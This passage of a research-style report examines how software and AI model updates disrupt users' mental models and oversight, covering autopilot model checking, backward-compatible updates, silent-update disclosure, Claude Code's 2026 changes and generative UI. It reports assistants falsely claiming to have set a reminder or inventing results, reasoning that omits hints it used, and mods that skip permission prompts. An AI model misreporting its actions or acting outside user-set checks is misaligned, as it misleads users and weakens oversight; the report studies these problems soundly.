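| Captain selects airspeed mode | Airspeed | On | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling-off | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Captain sets a new vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | No | Yes |

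The autopilot changes mode in the third row, but the pilot's expectation stays correct until the captain does something that would have been harmless a few seconds earlier. A user's mental model can therefore be out of date for some time before the error matters.

### Searching every sequence of events

It is easy to find this divergence by hand when the incident has already happened. A model checker is a program that can look for such divergences in advance. Rushby used one called Murφ, developed at Stanford University, and gave it the rules for both machines and a condition that should always hold:

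*The pilot believes there is a limit exactly when capture is on or the mode is levelling-off.*

Murφ starts from an initial state, applies the rules in every possible order, and checks the condition in each new state. If the condition fails, it prints the events that led there. Otherwise it continues until it finds no new states. The search has to end because there are only 16 combinations of the four modes, capture on or off, and a believed limit on or off. In 0.24 seconds, Murφ found the same pattern as in the incident: the pilot switches capture on, the aircraft nears its altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

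The model checker tries every possible sequence, but it represents the pilot with only a few lines of rules. A test pilot in a simulator behaves more like a real pilot but can try only a small fraction of the sequences. Rushby recommended using both methods.

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the original problem by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping capture on until the aircraft reaches its target altitude and switching it off when the mode becomes altitude hold. The altitude limit would then still apply if the captain changed the vertical speed while the aircraft was levelling off.

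Rushby ran the repaired design through Murφ, which found a new divergence. Selecting altitude hold partway through a climb now switched capture off, so a pilot who then resumed climbing might wrongly believe the limit still applied. Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold only suspended the limit. Murφ then found a third problem. If the pilot pressed the capture button to cancel the limit while the aircraft was levelling off, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and Murφ found no further divergence in the seven states that remained.

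Despite the clean result, the last repair works only if the pilot knows that the button does nothing at that moment, because Rushby's rule ignores the button press in the pilot's mental model as well as in the autopilot. Rushby chose this repair for simplicity and noted that the best solution was not obvious.

Rushby also tested a pilot who sometimes forgets whether the limit is on. He added a light to the repaired design to show whether capture was on, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after each action. But this depends on the pilot checking the light every time, which a busy person may not do.

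The analysis shows that a particular design can mislead a pilot who holds a particular belief. Rushby did not interview pilots to find out whether they held this belief, and he did not know whether the rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot. The method also leaves out tiredness, distraction and difficulty recalling the right mental model.

### When a system can write new tools

A model checker needs a list of states and rules. People can write that list for an autopilot because the manufacturer fixes the modes before regulators certify the aircraft. New software may change the modes, as the pilots with three versions found, but each version has a fixed set.

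An agent that writes its own tools can gain new actions after an analyst has checked the existing ones. The mail-reading agent described earlier worked at first by clicking and taking screenshots. An analyst could have listed those actions and examined every order in which they might occur. Once the agent gained a tool that ran code inside the browser, it could do things that were not on the list. Even if the analyst had found no problems, that result would not apply to the agent with its new tool.

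The analyst could instead model the limits on what any tool may do. Rushby's analysis suggests this could work, because its rules also allowed sequences that are physically impossible, such as an aircraft reaching its altitude before getting near it. Extra sequences can produce false alarms, but they cannot hide a real violation of a condition that must always hold. If the condition holds in every sequence a loose model allows, it also holds in any stricter model.

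Suppose a user believes that an agent can never delete mail. The analyst could write a single rule that lets a new tool do anything the harness permits. If the harness blocks deletion by every tool, the belief stays true whatever tools the agent writes. If the harness permits deletion, the search will find a sequence in which the belief fails. This requires someone to state in advance what may change, and the harness to enforce those limits. The approach would also leave out much of what users care about, such as whether the agent will summarise a message accurately. Rushby did not test the method on AI systems, so this extension is an inference from how it works.

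Rushby's method may be easier to apply to announced updates. He suggested taking the mental model that pilots had learned on one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, and checking it against another, such as the A340. Any divergence would show what pilots needed to relearn. A software provider could compare two versions of its settings in the same way to catch familiar settings whose meaning has changed, as happened with a display setting in the coding agent Claude Code in early 2026.

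### Surprises among users of language models

Two recent studies looked for similar problems among people who use language models, though neither tested a change to an interface. In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) followed eight master's students in Paris for seven months as they used ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral in internships, research and other professional work. The researchers held 30 hours of group meetings and read more than 600 of the students' conversations with the models.

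Several students expected to learn through practice how to get the results they wanted, but didn't. One, Agnès, found that more precise requests only made the answers seem more random. Some stopped writing careful prompts. Another, Tobias, liked to add that a request was very important for work, but admitted it was hard to tell whether this helped. Students also learned when to stop prompting and work without the model, much as Shneiderman had said that operators switch off automation they cannot predict.

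Alcaras and Ricci compare this experience to automation surprises, but note that the students' surprise did not fade as they became familiar with the models. The comparison is their interpretation of what eight people said and wrote. They did not ask the students to predict a model's behaviour and count the errors, as one could with pilots. The MD-88 autopilot in Rushby's analysis always responds the same way to the same event in the same state, so a pilot could in principle learn its rules. A language model, however, can give different answers to the same prompt even if nobody has changed it, so a clearer display of its current mode would not remove that kind of surprise.

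Mistaken beliefs about what an assistant can do are a closer match to the gaps that Sarter and Woods found. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2026) looked for such beliefs in 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. The assistant could only read and write text. It could not access the web, run code or remember earlier conversations. The researchers used language models to pick out likely cases, then checked those cases themselves.

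They found 450 conversations in which the user seemed to assume an ability that the assistant lacked or to treat it as a calculator. In 221, the user expected it to read a web page or another online resource. In 85, the user asked it to do a calculation, and in 84 to run code. Another 62 users wanted a picture, a sound or other non-text output. Many current assistants can do these things, so the counts describe an older product. The screening may also have missed cases, so the counts are not a reliable estimate of how common such beliefs were even then.

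O'Brien and colleagues counted requests and inferred users' beliefs from them. Someone who asks an assistant to run a program may think it can, may be trying it out, or may have pasted in a homework question without reading it closely. The users in the chat logs were anonymous, so nobody could ask them what they expected, as Sarter and Woods could with their pilots.

The logs do show that the assistant often failed to make its limits clear. It explicitly said it lacked the ability in only about a quarter of the conversations involving web access and just over a third of those involving running code. It sometimes invented a result instead. When one user asked for a reminder to call somebody in two days, the assistant said it had set one, although it could not set reminders.

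Users repeated some mistakes more than others. O'Brien and colleagues treated each internet address as roughly one person. At 18% of the addresses where someone had wrongly expected web access, the same mistake appeared in at least one other conversation. No address had a second conversation asking for a picture or other non-text output. One possible reason is that a missing picture is obvious, while an invented summary of a web page can look real. This would fit Woods and Sarter's point about weak feedback, but people whose picture requests failed may have stopped using the service.

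It is harder to tell from the logs whether mistaken beliefs led users to miss errors. In one conversation, the assistant calculated Earth's effective temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, when the usual answer is about 255, and the user went on to the next problem. The user seems to have missed the error, but may have checked the answer elsewhere.

The service never had web access or a way to run code, so these users' beliefs also can't have gone out of date because it lost an ability. Some users may have brought their expectations from other products. OpenAI began offering a tool for running Python code with GPT-4 in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. A request that was reasonable in one chat window could therefore be mistaken in another that looked much the same.

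## Model updates that disrupt what users have learned

People who work with an AI adviser for long enough learn roughly where it goes wrong. A doctor might find that a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital is reliable for elderly patients but poor for younger ones, and so double-check only the younger ones. This saves time as long as the program keeps failing in the same places. If the developer installs a better model, the screen may look the same while the errors move to patients the doctor no longer checks.

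### How people learn where an adviser fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of learning with a game. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to inspect objects on an imaginary assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always produced the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

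The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not become good at inspecting. They could only learn when to distrust Marvin, which failed on objects with certain visible features. For one worker, Marvin failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. After several more losses, the worker was overriding Marvin on the blue ones too, but then accepted its advice on a red one and lost money again. From then on, the worker overrode Marvin on every small circle. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

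Workers scored higher when Marvin's failures followed a simple pattern, such as all red squares, than when they followed a more complicated one, such as all red squares and all small circles. They also did better when the pattern had no exceptions. But the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. That may also have removed some who tried and never found the pattern, so the results probably make the patterns look easier to learn than they were.

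### A better adviser and a worse result

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues used the same game to test what happens when the adviser changes. Workers played 150 rounds, and at round 75 the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%.

For one group, the new Marvin made no new errors. If it had failed on all blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, the new Marvin failed on some objects that the old one had labelled correctly. For a third group, the new Marvin was more accurate but kept the same pattern of failures. The researchers also recorded how workers did without an update.

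Workers did better after the update if their Marvin made no new errors. If it did make new errors, their results fell and then levelled off as they learned the new pattern, and they did worse than workers who had kept the old, less accurate version.

This is more direct evidence that change can weaken oversight than the toolbar or cockpit studies provide. The researchers knew when the system changed, and the workers' choices showed in which cases they had learned to trust it. When it failed in those cases after the change, they accepted its errors and lost money.

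The result depended a lot on the payments, though. Over the last 75 rounds, a worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin could expect to earn $2.40 with the old version and $2.55 with the new one. Accepting a single new error cost 16 cents, more than the 15 cents the update could add. Bansal and colleagues made errors expensive to imitate high-stakes work. If errors had cost less, or the game had lasted longer, the same update might have left workers better off.

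### Measuring compatibility

An update is compatible to the extent that it preserves the old model's correct answers. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a score. If h₁ is the old model and h₂ the new one, then:

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update breaks nothing that used to work. Suppose a user has 100 cases. The old model is right on 80 of them, and the user accepts its answers there. It is wrong on the other 20, which the user has learned to check and correct every time. The developer can then release one of two updates:

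| | Old model | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 cases the user accepts | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Right on the 20 cases the user checks | 0 | 18 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Compatibility with the old model | – | 72/80 = 0.90 | 80/80 = 1 |
| Errors that pass unchecked | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Update A is the more accurate model, but a user who keeps the old habits will now let eight errors through. Its 18 fixes don't help this user, who was already correcting those errors. Update B fixes only five errors, but the same user lets none through.

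Update A could still be better in the long run. A user who learned its new pattern perfectly would have to check only 10 cases, compared with 15 for Update B. But that pattern may be harder to learn if the 10 errors no longer share an obvious feature.

The score compares two models and does not account for what any particular user believes. If a doctor already double-checks every patient over 80, new errors about those patients lower the score but do not harm that doctor. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with one person's mental model, but a company with many users can rarely track what each of them expects. The score instead uses the old model's correct answers as a stand-in for the answers people trust.

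### Training a model to avoid new errors

Developers normally train a model to minimise a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. A common choice is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. This loss takes no account of the previous model, so training has no reason to preserve what users have learned. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance:

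L_c = L + λD

Here D equals L if the old model got the case right and 0 if it got the case wrong. The developer chooses the weight λ, and setting it to 0 leaves training unchanged. At λ = 1, a case that the old model got right counts twice as much as one it got wrong, so training pushes the new model harder to get that case right too. The researchers also tried penalizing the new model for differing from the old one, but doing this on every case tends to copy the old model's mistakes too.

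They tested the idea on real records, using models to predict whether a convicted person would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die and whether a borrower would default. For each prediction, they trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. With ordinary training, the new models performed better but had compatibility scores of only 0.40 to 0.76. Adding the penalty raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance and then with larger losses.

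A model trained on 200 examples is a very weak starting point, so these scores may be worse than those of a typical commercial update. The researchers also didn't test the retrained models with people.

### Broken answers in language models

Updates to language models also turn some correct answers into wrong ones. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the negative flip rate, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. This rate equals 1 − C, where C is the share that the new model still gets right.

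On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly. Its successor, Qwen3, scored 2.1 percentage points higher but got 365 of those 1,245 wrong, a flip rate of 29.3%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3 got wrong only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, or 2.6%. Sheng and Lu had each model always choose its most likely next word, so random variation did not cause the flips.

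The MMLU-Pro figure probably overstates how much a user would lose. The models were small and answered without step-by-step reasoning, and Qwen2.5 got fewer than half the questions right. Some of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which no user could have learned to rely on. In line with this, the multiple-choice answers that flipped tended to be those the old model had given with little confidence.

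Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three trials, the signals that compared the two models caught 27% to 31% of the broken answers. But sending a request back can also replace a correct new answer with a wrong old one, so accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, by 1.8 points on 164 programming problems. No single signal worked best for every task or update.

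Flip rates leave out cases that both the old and new models get wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) argues that if an update can't improve an answer, the answer should at least stay consistent with what users expect. A translator who knows that a program always mistranslates a legal term the same way can correct the error in seconds. If the next version mistranslates the term in several different ways, the flip rate stays the same but the translator has more work.

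### Whether users notice

Losses like these would be smaller if users could tell when a model had changed and then checked its output more. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice such changes, using software that finds matches for faces in historical photographs. Each participant searched for eight people. For each search, the researchers chose at random between a Microsoft face-recognition model from 2017 and one from 2021, without telling the participant which. Participants had difficulty noticing when the model changed, although the researchers had predicted that they would be able to tell. In a separate two-week diary study, ten regular users of a Civil War photography site could switch between the models themselves. Across the two studies, people formed conflicting theories about how the models differed.

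Users of a chatbot may know its habits much better. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protests after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Some users had learned the model's quirks, developed elaborate prompts and built their work around its outputs. They described its replacement as less creative and less reliable, and objected to having no choice. Their experience shows that users can lose months of learning even when they know about an update. Because the study collected complaints, it can't show how many users noticed nothing or preferred the new model.

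### Update opacity

Users can know that a model has changed without knowing why its answers are different. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts who inspect a system can't explain, in general, why its current version gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input.

Suppose a doctor accepts a diagnostic program's diagnosis of a patient. After an update, the program gives a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. The doctor can't assume that the newer answer is right, because retraining a model on more data can make it worse for some groups of patients. Hatherley argues that a doctor who can't find out why the answer changed may defer to the program out of exhaustion, or because it is the latest version. Hatherley also expects such a doctor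 to take longer to correct their mental model of the program.

This last claim is a prediction with only indirect evidence. The workers in the assembly-line game relearned when Marvin fails from their winnings and losses alone, so people can sometimes manage by knowing where a system fails without knowing why. But they saw the result of each decision immediately. A doctor may not learn for a month whether a patient returns to hospital, and an explanation is more valuable when feedback is that slow.

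One objection is that human advice can also change without explanation. Specialists change their advice, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley accepts that this can cause harm, and cites the confusion among health workers when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, and usually affects far fewer decisions than a widely used program.

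Hatherley considers several remedies and finds a weakness in each:

- **Explanations of the model's answers.** Existing tools can highlight the part of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis, but they cover only the current version. A tool could instead compare two versions, though it would probably give only an approximation of what had changed, and a plausible but wrong explanation could make users overconfident.
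- **Update cards.** Developers could issue a short document with each update, listing changes in accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. These would be hard to maintain for a model that changes every other day, and too general to settle a particular case.
- **Testing before release.** Tests can establish that a model has improved on average, but the pair can still do worse.
- **Compatible updates.** These protect what users have learned but tend to limit how much the model can improve. In some fields it is also hard to calculate the score. Doctors have no agreed test for sepsis, for example, so developers can't always say which of a model's answers were right.
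- **Interpretable models.** Developers can build models simple enough for users to follow, which would remove the opacity altogether. They may be less accurate, although researchers disagree about how often.

Hatherley concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice in high-stakes work until the other remedies improve. This is more practical for a hospital's readmission predictor, which could be a short decision tree, than for a language model.

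### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much AI companies disclose about changes to models already in use. They call an update silent if it alters the system's behaviour and the provider doesn't publicly link the change to a named version and a date. Such updates can include changes to a safety filter, the provider's standing instructions or a default setting, as in the changes to Claude Code that Anthropic described in an April 2026 postmortem.

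Their scorecard, published in August 2026, has 29 questions for companies that offer their own models, with a maximum of 37 points. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Most published a good deal about safety, but not in a form that outsiders could connect to the model they were using:

| Practice | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Give models dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
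| Publish safety measurements | 7 |
| Document a version name that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| List which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Name the exact version tested in a safety evaluation | 1 |
| Let outsiders link the model being served to its evaluation | 0 |

A versioned name helps only if it keeps referring to the same model. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases over 19 months. It recorded the releases in its release notes, but a customer's program could start using a different model without anyone editing it. OpenAI's detailed safety report on GPT-5 covered "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers could request a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report didn't specify which dated version had produced its results.

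Chatbot users had even less information than developers, because none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and a developer service disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. Outsiders who ran their own tests risked legal trouble, because six of the nine companies had terms that prohibited benchmarking or could be read as prohibiting it.

Stronger guarantees are technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from that version's contents. Anyone who records the hash during a test can later check that the same version is still running.

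One person did all the scoring. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score the companies independently, so the one-point gap between OpenAI and Cohere means little. The zero in the last row of the table is more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. The scorecard measures only what companies make public, not how often they change their models silently or whether users miss errors as a result.

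### The case against freezing a model

Never updating the model protects what users have learned, but it also preserves the model's old errors. In the example with 100 cases, the old model looked harmless only because the user caught all 20 of its errors. Real users are less careful. If the user checks half of those 20 cases, ten errors get through with the old model, nine with Update A and an average of 7.5 with Update B. If the user checks only a quarter, the figures are 15, 9.5 and 11.25, so Update A, the incompatible one, is the best of the three. Compatibility therefore matters most to people who already supervise the system well.

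A frozen model can also become less accurate as the world around it changes. Hatherley gives the example of a hospital that replaces its records software, so that the same information reaches the model in a different format. A hospital's patients can change too, as when wealthier people move into a poor area. In both cases the doctor's mental model of the AI goes out of date even though the AI has stayed the same.

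Providers can partly avoid this dilemma by keeping the old version available for a time, as the Civil War photography site did. Users can then compare the two versions on cases they know well before deciding which to trust. For medical devices, US regulators can also approve a plan for future changes, so that a manufacturer does not have to either freeze the model or update it without review.

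## Claude Code in early 2026: less on screen and changed defaults

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer types a request into a terminal, a text-only window, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes or the programmer interrupts it. Between January and April 2026, Anthropic reduced what programmers could see of this work and changed several defaults that affected its quality. Claude writes much of the product's code, but Anthropic decided to make these changes.

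People complained that the changes hid information they wanted to see, and many explained what they had used it for.

### "Read 3 files"

Claude Code used to name the files it opened and the patterns it searched for. Version 2.1.20, released on 27 January, replaced these names with counts such as "Read 3 files". Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, described the change as hiding file-level detail. For that version, Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) mentions the summaries only to note that their verbs would switch from present to past tense when a step finished. Anyone who relied on the changelog would not have learned that the names had been removed.

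Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, answered the critics on the forum Hacker News, posting as bcherny. One critic, a chief technology officer, worked on a large codebase in which files containing the word "payment" might belong to unrelated parts of the business. About once a day, the agent started in the wrong part. The critic wanted to see the file names for the first three seconds, confirm that the agent was looking in the right place, and move on to another task. Another user watched the names to judge when to interrupt and supply missing context.

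Others wanted a record. A retired engineer who had never used such tools suggested, as a security check, a log that people could filter for events such as access to critical directories. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, an unofficial patch, restores the file names because a session's history is harder to skim without them.

The change was worst for people who cannot skim. A screen-reader user who runs technology at an accessibility company told Boris Cherny that a screen reader reads every line aloud in order. Showing the file names had been a usable middle ground between giving no information and giving far too much.

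Cherny defended the change by saying that when Claude Code first came out, the model could work for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but that it now often ran for minutes, hours or days. He argued that listing every step could make it hard to find the edits and commands that mattered most to the user. He also said that Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month and that most users preferred it, but gave no figures.

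Both arguments are plausible. Nobody can read every line of a run that lasts hours, so a shorter display might help people notice a suspicious edit. But the officer's three-second check requires file names, not just a count of files. The GitHub request to restore the names had drawn 184 reactions when the patch's description was written, which suggests that many people wanted them back but not that anyone missed more errors without them. Researchers could test this by giving programmers an agent that sometimes opens the wrong files and comparing how often they stop it with and without the names. Neither Anthropic nor its critics reported such a test.

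### A setting with a new meaning

Claude Code already had a "verbose mode", which showed the agent's full output. Anthropic didn't add a separate option for file names. It reduced verbose mode to show them and moved the remaining detail to a view that opens with Ctrl+O:

| What the user wants to see | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only | Not available | Default display |
| File names | Default display | Verbose mode |
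| Everything | Verbose mode | Ctrl+O |

In the Hacker News thread, people kept asking for file names instead of verbose mode, and Cherny kept replying that verbose mode now showed file names. Many were judging the setting by what it used to do. This differs slightly from mode confusion, because they knew which setting was on but were wrong about what verbose mode did. Some of the objections were accurate at the time, since verbose mode still printed the output of sub-agents, the helpers that the main agent starts. Cherny promised to remove that output from verbose mode in the next release.

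One commenter said that renaming a button confuses fewer users than changing what it does, because people who can't find the old button look for the documentation. Cherny agreed that "in hindsight, we probably should have renamed it."

The thread documents the first three steps by which a change can lead to lost oversight: the setting changed, users' understanding of it went out of date, and they wrongly predicted that turning it on would flood their screens. As a result, some left it off even though it would have given them roughly what they wanted. Nobody in the thread traced a missed error to the misunderstanding.

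The shortcut Ctrl+O changed too. On 8 April, in an optional display mode, it began to open a "focus view" that showed only the prompt, a one-line summary of the agent's actions and the final answer. A week later, Anthropic gave the focus view its own command and made Ctrl+O switch only between the normal and detailed views. It had just added a "verbose" label to the detailed view so that users could tell which view they were in.

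Anthropic has restored part of what it removed. According to Anthropic's changelog, the agent's current file or search pattern has appeared beneath the summary line since 17 February. *Show File in Collapsed Read* notes that it disappears when the step ends. A user watching live can therefore still notice a mistake, but a user who returns later has to open another view to see what the agent read. Anthropic's settings page still listed verbose mode as an option in June. In October, Anthropic shortened the display again in its VS Code extension, which now shows one status line for each background sub-agent and keeps the full transcripts in a separate list.

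Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a planning document for the rival agent Qwen Code, notes that Qwen Code shows details by default and saves the user's preference, while Claude Code hides them by default and resets the choice on restart.

### Hidden reasoning

Claude models write out reasoning before they answer or act. Claude Code had already collapsed this text under a label that users could expand with a keystroke. *Always Show Thinking*, another unofficial patch, keeps the text expanded and cites a GitHub request with 195 reactions.

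Anthropic then stopped producing the summaries of reasoning that the label had hidden. The code that does this has the date 12 February 2026 in its name, although the changelog lists the new default under 1 April. In a later Hacker News thread, Cherny called it "a UI-only change" that did not affect the reasoning itself. Anthropic made the change because most people didn't look at the summaries and skipping them saved time. Users could restore them with a setting.

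But the change also removed the reasoning from the transcripts that Claude Code saves on users' computers, so users lost evidence as well as a display. The GitHub complaint *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* estimated that the model's reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny replied that the missing text had probably skewed the analysis, but he also named two real changes to the model's reasoning. On 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, the model began deciding for itself how long to reason. On 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of effort. Only the first change came early enough to explain a fall by late February. Anthropic had changed how much the model reasoned at about the same time as it hid the reasoning, so users could not easily tell the two changes apart.

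Cherny later read five transcripts from a user who had kept effort on high. The model had been correct on turns with deep reasoning but had invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, on turns with no reasoning. Seeing that those turns had no reasoning might have warned the user.

Commenters disagreed about how much people can learn from the reasoning. Several said they read it so they could stop the agent when it headed the wrong way. Another had often seen confused reasoning followed by the right action. A third quoted Anthropic's own research, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints to reach its answers but mentioned them only 25% of the time. The reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to why a model did something, but it can still be useful in other ways. One user often noticed while reading it that their prompt was missing an instruction.

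### The April postmortem

On 23 April, after weeks of complaints that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company traced the decline to three changes, which also affected Claude Cowork and its toolkit for building agents. The changes did not affect developers who called the models directly.

| Change | In effect | Models | Result |
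|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster but less intelligent work |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

**Effort.** On high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic lowered the default to medium and announced this in a dialog box, then added start-up notices and a visible effort selector when users complained. Most users stayed on medium. Some may have preferred the speed, but one commenter in Cherny's thread had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and estimated losing perhaps a day's work. Announcing a change does not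 guarantee that users understand how the tool now behaves. When Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, the changelog entry listed business customers and people who pay by usage, but not individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. By the time of the postmortem, high effort or above was the default for everyone.

Anthropic's servers temporarily store a processed copy of each conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. That copy is gone after an idle hour, so Anthropic tried to save returning users money by deleting the model's older reasoning once, when they resumed. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent kept editing files and running commands with less and less record of its reasons. The repeated deletions also prevented the stored copies from being reused, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

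Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions to the model, limiting text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal tests found no problem. After complaints, Anthropic removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed scores 3% lower for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The limit would also have shortened the running commentary that users read to follow the agent's work, though Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss this.

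The dates help explain why the complaints seemed vague. Imagine two colleagues who both use Opus 4.6. One has set effort to high by hand and never leaves a session idle, so she sees no change until 16 April. The other keeps the default effort and leaves sessions idle over long lunch breaks. He gets weaker work from 4 March, and from 26 March the agent is also forgetful in sessions he resumes after lunch. His results recover on 10 April and get worse again on 16 April. If the two compared notes on 1 April, they would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Since a language model's answers vary anyway, each could reasonably attribute the difference to luck or a badly written prompt. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users did assume the problem was their own.

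Anthropic also had trouble diagnosing the problems. Its staff's own use and its standard tests did not reproduce them at first, and it took over a week to find the cause of the memory bug. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning made the bug harder for engineers to find in testing, because it suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions.

Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions, that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and that security professionals warned of dangerously poor code. The postmortem confirms that the agent's work got worse, but nobody measured whether people also caught fewer of its errors. Those who complained had noticed that something was wrong, so their oversight was working at least in part. Users who had learned to leave certain tasks unchecked, like the workers who trusted Marvin in the assembly-line game,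 were most at risk and would have had little reason to complain.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version, test every change to the standing instructions on each model, and release risky changes gradually. In July, Willison (2026), an independent developer, reported that the Claude Code team gives new features to Anthropic employees first and releases only those the employees keep using. As in the toolbar experiment, continued use is weak evidence that people can follow what the software is doing.

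### Mods that Claude writes

By the autumn of 2026, Claude could change parts of Claude Code by writing "mods", add-ons that can draw panels in the terminal, put text in the prompt box and call tools. At first, Claude Code asked the user before turning on a mod that Claude had written. According to Anthropic's changelog, since 9 November it no longer asks in two modes that people use to avoid constant permission requests.

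The same release let mods make their own tool calls without a permission prompt, even where the user had set a rule to be asked first. Rules that forbid an action still apply. A programmer who wants to keep Claude away from a folder of passwords therefore needs to forbid access to it, because a rule that only requires Claude to ask would not stop a mod.

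## Interfaces that a language model generates for each request

A mod adds a panel to a program that its users already know. Some AI products go further and generate a whole new screen for each request, one that not even the product's developers have seen before. Researchers call this generative UI (user interface).

On 18 November 2025, Google began offering interfaces that a language model generates for each request, in the Gemini app and, for paying subscribers in the US, in Google Search. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) announced the feature in a blog post titled *Generative UI*. For example, a user who asks for a Van Gogh gallery with the story behind each painting gets a small web application built for that request.

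An adaptive menu can make a user's mental model outdated. A user has no mental model of a newly generated page, so the risks are instead that they never form one or that they expect the page to work like the last one they saw.

### From a prompt to a working page

A longer paper, also called *Generative UI*, by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), explains how the system works and reproduces the instructions from an early prototype. That version turned a prompt into a page in five steps:

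1. The system combines the user's prompt with about 3,000 words of instructions, the date and, if the user shares it, their location. The instructions tell the model to build an interactive application even when a line of text would do. Someone who asks "what's the time?" should get a working clock.
2. The model plans the page. The instructions tell it to search the web for any facts about real people, places or events, think of about 12 features and drop the weak ones.
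3. The model writes the complete page, including the code that makes it interactive. A server provides tools such as web search and image generation, and can send images straight to the user's browser.
4. Small programs called post-processors fix common faults. They insert the keys that map services require, repair broken code and deal with icons that the model has made up. They also add code that reports errors.
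5. The browser displays the result.

None of the post-processors listed in the paper checks whether the page is accurate or whether its buttons work as labeled. The prototype's instructions require the model to support every factual claim with search results, but the model can fail to follow them. In its announcement, Google acknowledges occasional inaccuracies.

When the user asks for a change, the instructions tell the model to modify the existing page but write out the whole page again. The parts the user didn't mention therefore stay the same only if the model copies them correctly.

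The model designs each page, but Google writes the instructions and chooses the model. When the researchers replaced a short passage on style with a more detailed one, called "Wizard Green", the pages took on the new look, including the icons. Changing the model had a larger effect. On one set of prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced errors in 60% of its pages and Gemini 3 in none. A user who gets a different page for the same request cannot tell whether Google changed something or the model made different choices.

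### What people preferred

To test the system, Leviathan and colleagues took 100 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and removed eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They compared the generated pages with four alternatives: plain text, text with headings and other simple formatting, the top Google Search result, and a web page that a human expert had made for the prompt. Two raters judged each pair.

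| Alternative | Preferred the generated page | Preferred the alternative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Formatted text | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| Top search result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
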